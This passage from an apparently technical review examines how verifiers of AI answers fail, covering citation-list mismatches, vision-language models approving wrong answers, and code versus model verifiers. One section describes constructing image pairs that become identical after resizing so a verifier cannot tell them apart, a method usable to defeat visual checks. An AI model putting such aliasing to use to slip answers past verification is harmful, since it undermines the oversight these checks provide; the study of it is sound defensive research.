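A small difference in filtering is enough to create the mismatched evidence lists described earlier. Suppose a model writes "a pedestrian is near the crossing [3]", but the verifier's software has filtered out the roadworks:

```
Model's list                       Verifier's list
1  van ahead of own car            1  van ahead of own car
2  roadworks beside the lane       2  pedestrian near crossing
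3  pedestrian near crossing
```

Entry 3 does not exist in the verifier's list, so the correct citation looks invented.

*CaVe-VLM-CoT*, a system that answers questions about images and retrieved text, prevents this by building both evidence lists with the same filters and the same limits of five pieces per search query and ten in total. The component that adds missing citations uses the same numbering. The paper does not report how many false rejections this prevents. Permanent identifiers such as Ped_03 should avoid the problem, because removing one entry does not rename the others.

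### Misjudging the right evidence

Some verifiers reach the wrong verdict even when given the right claim and evidence. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, tested this with 80 short clinical texts. Language models decided whether each text supported a statement, and a verification step then checked their reasoning. The paper's prose gives the verifier's accuracy as 98–100% for causal attribution (whether a treatment caused an outcome) and 20–60% for compositional grounding (whether a drug, dose, schedule and patient fit together).

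One of the compositional questions concerns fludarabine, a leukaemia drug. An elderly patient receives about five times the standard daily dose, for 14 days instead of five. A verifier that checks only whether the drug suits the disease finds no error, because the danger comes from the combination of drug, dose, duration and patient. Similarly, a driving verifier could confirm the position of every vehicle and still be wrong about whether there is room to overtake.

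The exact accuracy figures are unreliable because the paper's results table contradicts its prose. The table gives 60–98% for causal attribution and 16–49% for compositional grounding. When the researchers told the system which kind of reasoning each question required, the ranges were 75–95% and 25–90%. All 32 figures in the results table are identical to the accuracy of the models' initial answers in a second table, so they may not measure the verifier. In the second table, accuracy was never higher after revision than before it, although the prose describes large gains on some questions.

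A larger verifier may judge better. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* reports correct decisions on 9.9% of answers with an 8-billion-parameter verifier and 52.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing, possibly because an acceptable answer had to be both correct and well supported by its citations. If few answers met that standard, a verifier that approved almost everything would score this low.

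Adding the verification stages raised accuracy by 16.7 points with the larger verifier and 4.3 points with the smaller one. Some of the 16.7-point gain may have come from the larger verifier answering the questions itself, since it also outputs its own choice of answer and is about three times the size of the answering model. When it rejected an answer but could not supply a better one, it sometimes overrode a correct answer.

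Vision-language models often approve wrong answers even when given the image. In *SAGE* (2026), a model shown a photo of a sign reading "Moorgreen Hospital" gave a 98.6% probability of "yes" when asked whether the sign was for Stobhill Hospital. Code would easily catch this error if the record contained the sign's text.

*Verification Mirage*, the study of questions about medical images, tested possible remedies for such errors. Having the model answer again without access to its first answer hardly helped, because it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. A method called MirageCheck did better by turning the disagreement between two answers into a narrow visual question. In the street scene, if one answer were "van" and the other "SUV", the question might be whether the vehicle has side windows behind the front doors. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without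 being shown either label, and its answer decides the verdict.

MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40% on average. The published averages also imply that the share of right answers rejected rose from 16% to 38%. Over five rounds of revision, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking but was almost unchanged with MirageCheck, at 41.3%.

A verifier may also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), only 19 of 75 rejections of wrong answers to graduate-level science questions identified the actual error, and only 30 of 117 did for competition mathematics. A system that withholds rejected answers still benefits from these rejections, but one that asks for a revision sends the model a misleading comment.

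### Details that never reach the verifier

Many vision-language models shrink an image before processing it, which can erase details. In the simplest case, software replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. Pixels with brightness 90 and 110 become a single pixel of 100, as do two pixels of 100, so the original pair can't be recovered from the smaller image.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *Certified Interface Aliases* to construct pairs of images that have different correct answers but become identical after resizing. In one pair, one image has three marks and the other has two. The usual resizing methods are more complicated than averaging, but they still calculate weighted sums of pixels with whole-number weights, so the researchers can search for a pattern of brightness changes that the resizing cancels out exactly.

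A verifier that receives the same data for both images must accept the claim "there are three marks" with the same probability, *q*, for each. It is right with probability *q* on the first image and 1 − *q* on the second, so its average accuracy is 50%. In the earlier notation, *a* equals *b* on such pairs, so filtering cannot make the released answers more reliable.

The system needs new visual information, such as a higher-resolution crop of the original image, because reasoning for longer or looking again at the same resized image cannot help.

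In all 45 image pairs built for three models, the two images produced identical inputs. The researchers measured the models' verdicts on 18 of these pairs, and the verdict never differed between the two images. The method could construct such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined.

These cases are artificial, and Cakiroglu and colleagues did not measure how often the same thing causes ordinary errors. Among the configurations with a clear result, the construction worked only when the image's original dimensions were an exact multiple of its resized dimensions, which is rare for natural images. It does not work for models that process images at their original size.

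On 1,280 ordinary test items, neither a second look at the image nor longer reasoning improved the verifier's accuracy on average. Adding a higher-resolution crop, chosen without information about which part of the image mattered, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Using the results to choose the best of ten crops raised it by 3.5 points, so new visual information can help if the system can select the right part of the image.

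### Comparing code, models and combinations

Verifiers made of code tend to reject correct answers, while language models tend to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, most of them on mathematics and code, finds this pattern, with important exceptions. Unit tests are code, yet they often accept faulty programs because they try too few cases. In one test, the model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The survey concludes that whether a verifier tends to reject right answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it.

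For scenes, the most comparable figures come from *INSPECT* (2026), in which a visual verifier labels claims about the state of a robot assembly task as supported, contradicted or undecided. Using earlier video frames as well as the current one made the verifier more cautious.

The table combines these results. For *INSPECT*, the third column includes true claims that the verifier left undecided, and the last column covers claims that were false or could not be determined from the images. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that the code and the model make independent errors.

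| Verifier | Material | Right answers or claims not accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | Mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Vision-language model, self-check | Medical images | 16% | 73% |
| The same models with MirageCheck | Medical images | 38% | 40% |
| *INSPECT*, one frame | Robot assembly scenes | 57.8% | 5.3% |
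| *INSPECT*, with earlier frames | Robot assembly scenes | 67.2% | 1.7% |
| Code, with a model rechecking its rejections | Mathematics | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Code and model must both accept | Mathematics | 24.9% | 0% |

Letting a model recheck the answers that the code rejects nearly eliminates false rejections, but it also gives wrong answers that the code caught a second chance to pass, so the combination accepts as many wrong answers as the model alone. Requiring both the code and the model to accept an answer prevents this but rejects a quarter of the right answers. For a driving system, the better choice could depend on the claim, since wrongly rejecting "a pedestrian is ahead" and wrongly accepting "the lane is clear" are both dangerous.

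Rechecking is more worthwhile with a more selective model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rechecking the code's rejections recovered about 3% of right answers in mathematics, and more than 98% of all accepted answers were right. Two similar systems cited in the survey raised the accuracy of the models they trained by 2 to 3 points, using 6% and 26% more computing time. Neither result shows how well combining code and a model would work on scenes.

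The need for a language model as the verifier grows when answers vary more in form than numbers do. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared two verifiers on about 50,000 answers from many subjects that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Code accepted 22.2% of them and a trained language model accepted 78.7%. Code did worst on lists and free text. Some of the answers may have been wrong, since Gemini can also make mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples of verifiers rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one. A strict program rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the answering model had put the formula in a box, and OpenAI's o3 gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

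None of these studies compares code, a model and a combination of the two as verifiers on the same scene record. Scene descriptions contain more synonyms than mathematical answers, so code would probably reject more than 10.4% of correct free-text answers about a street.
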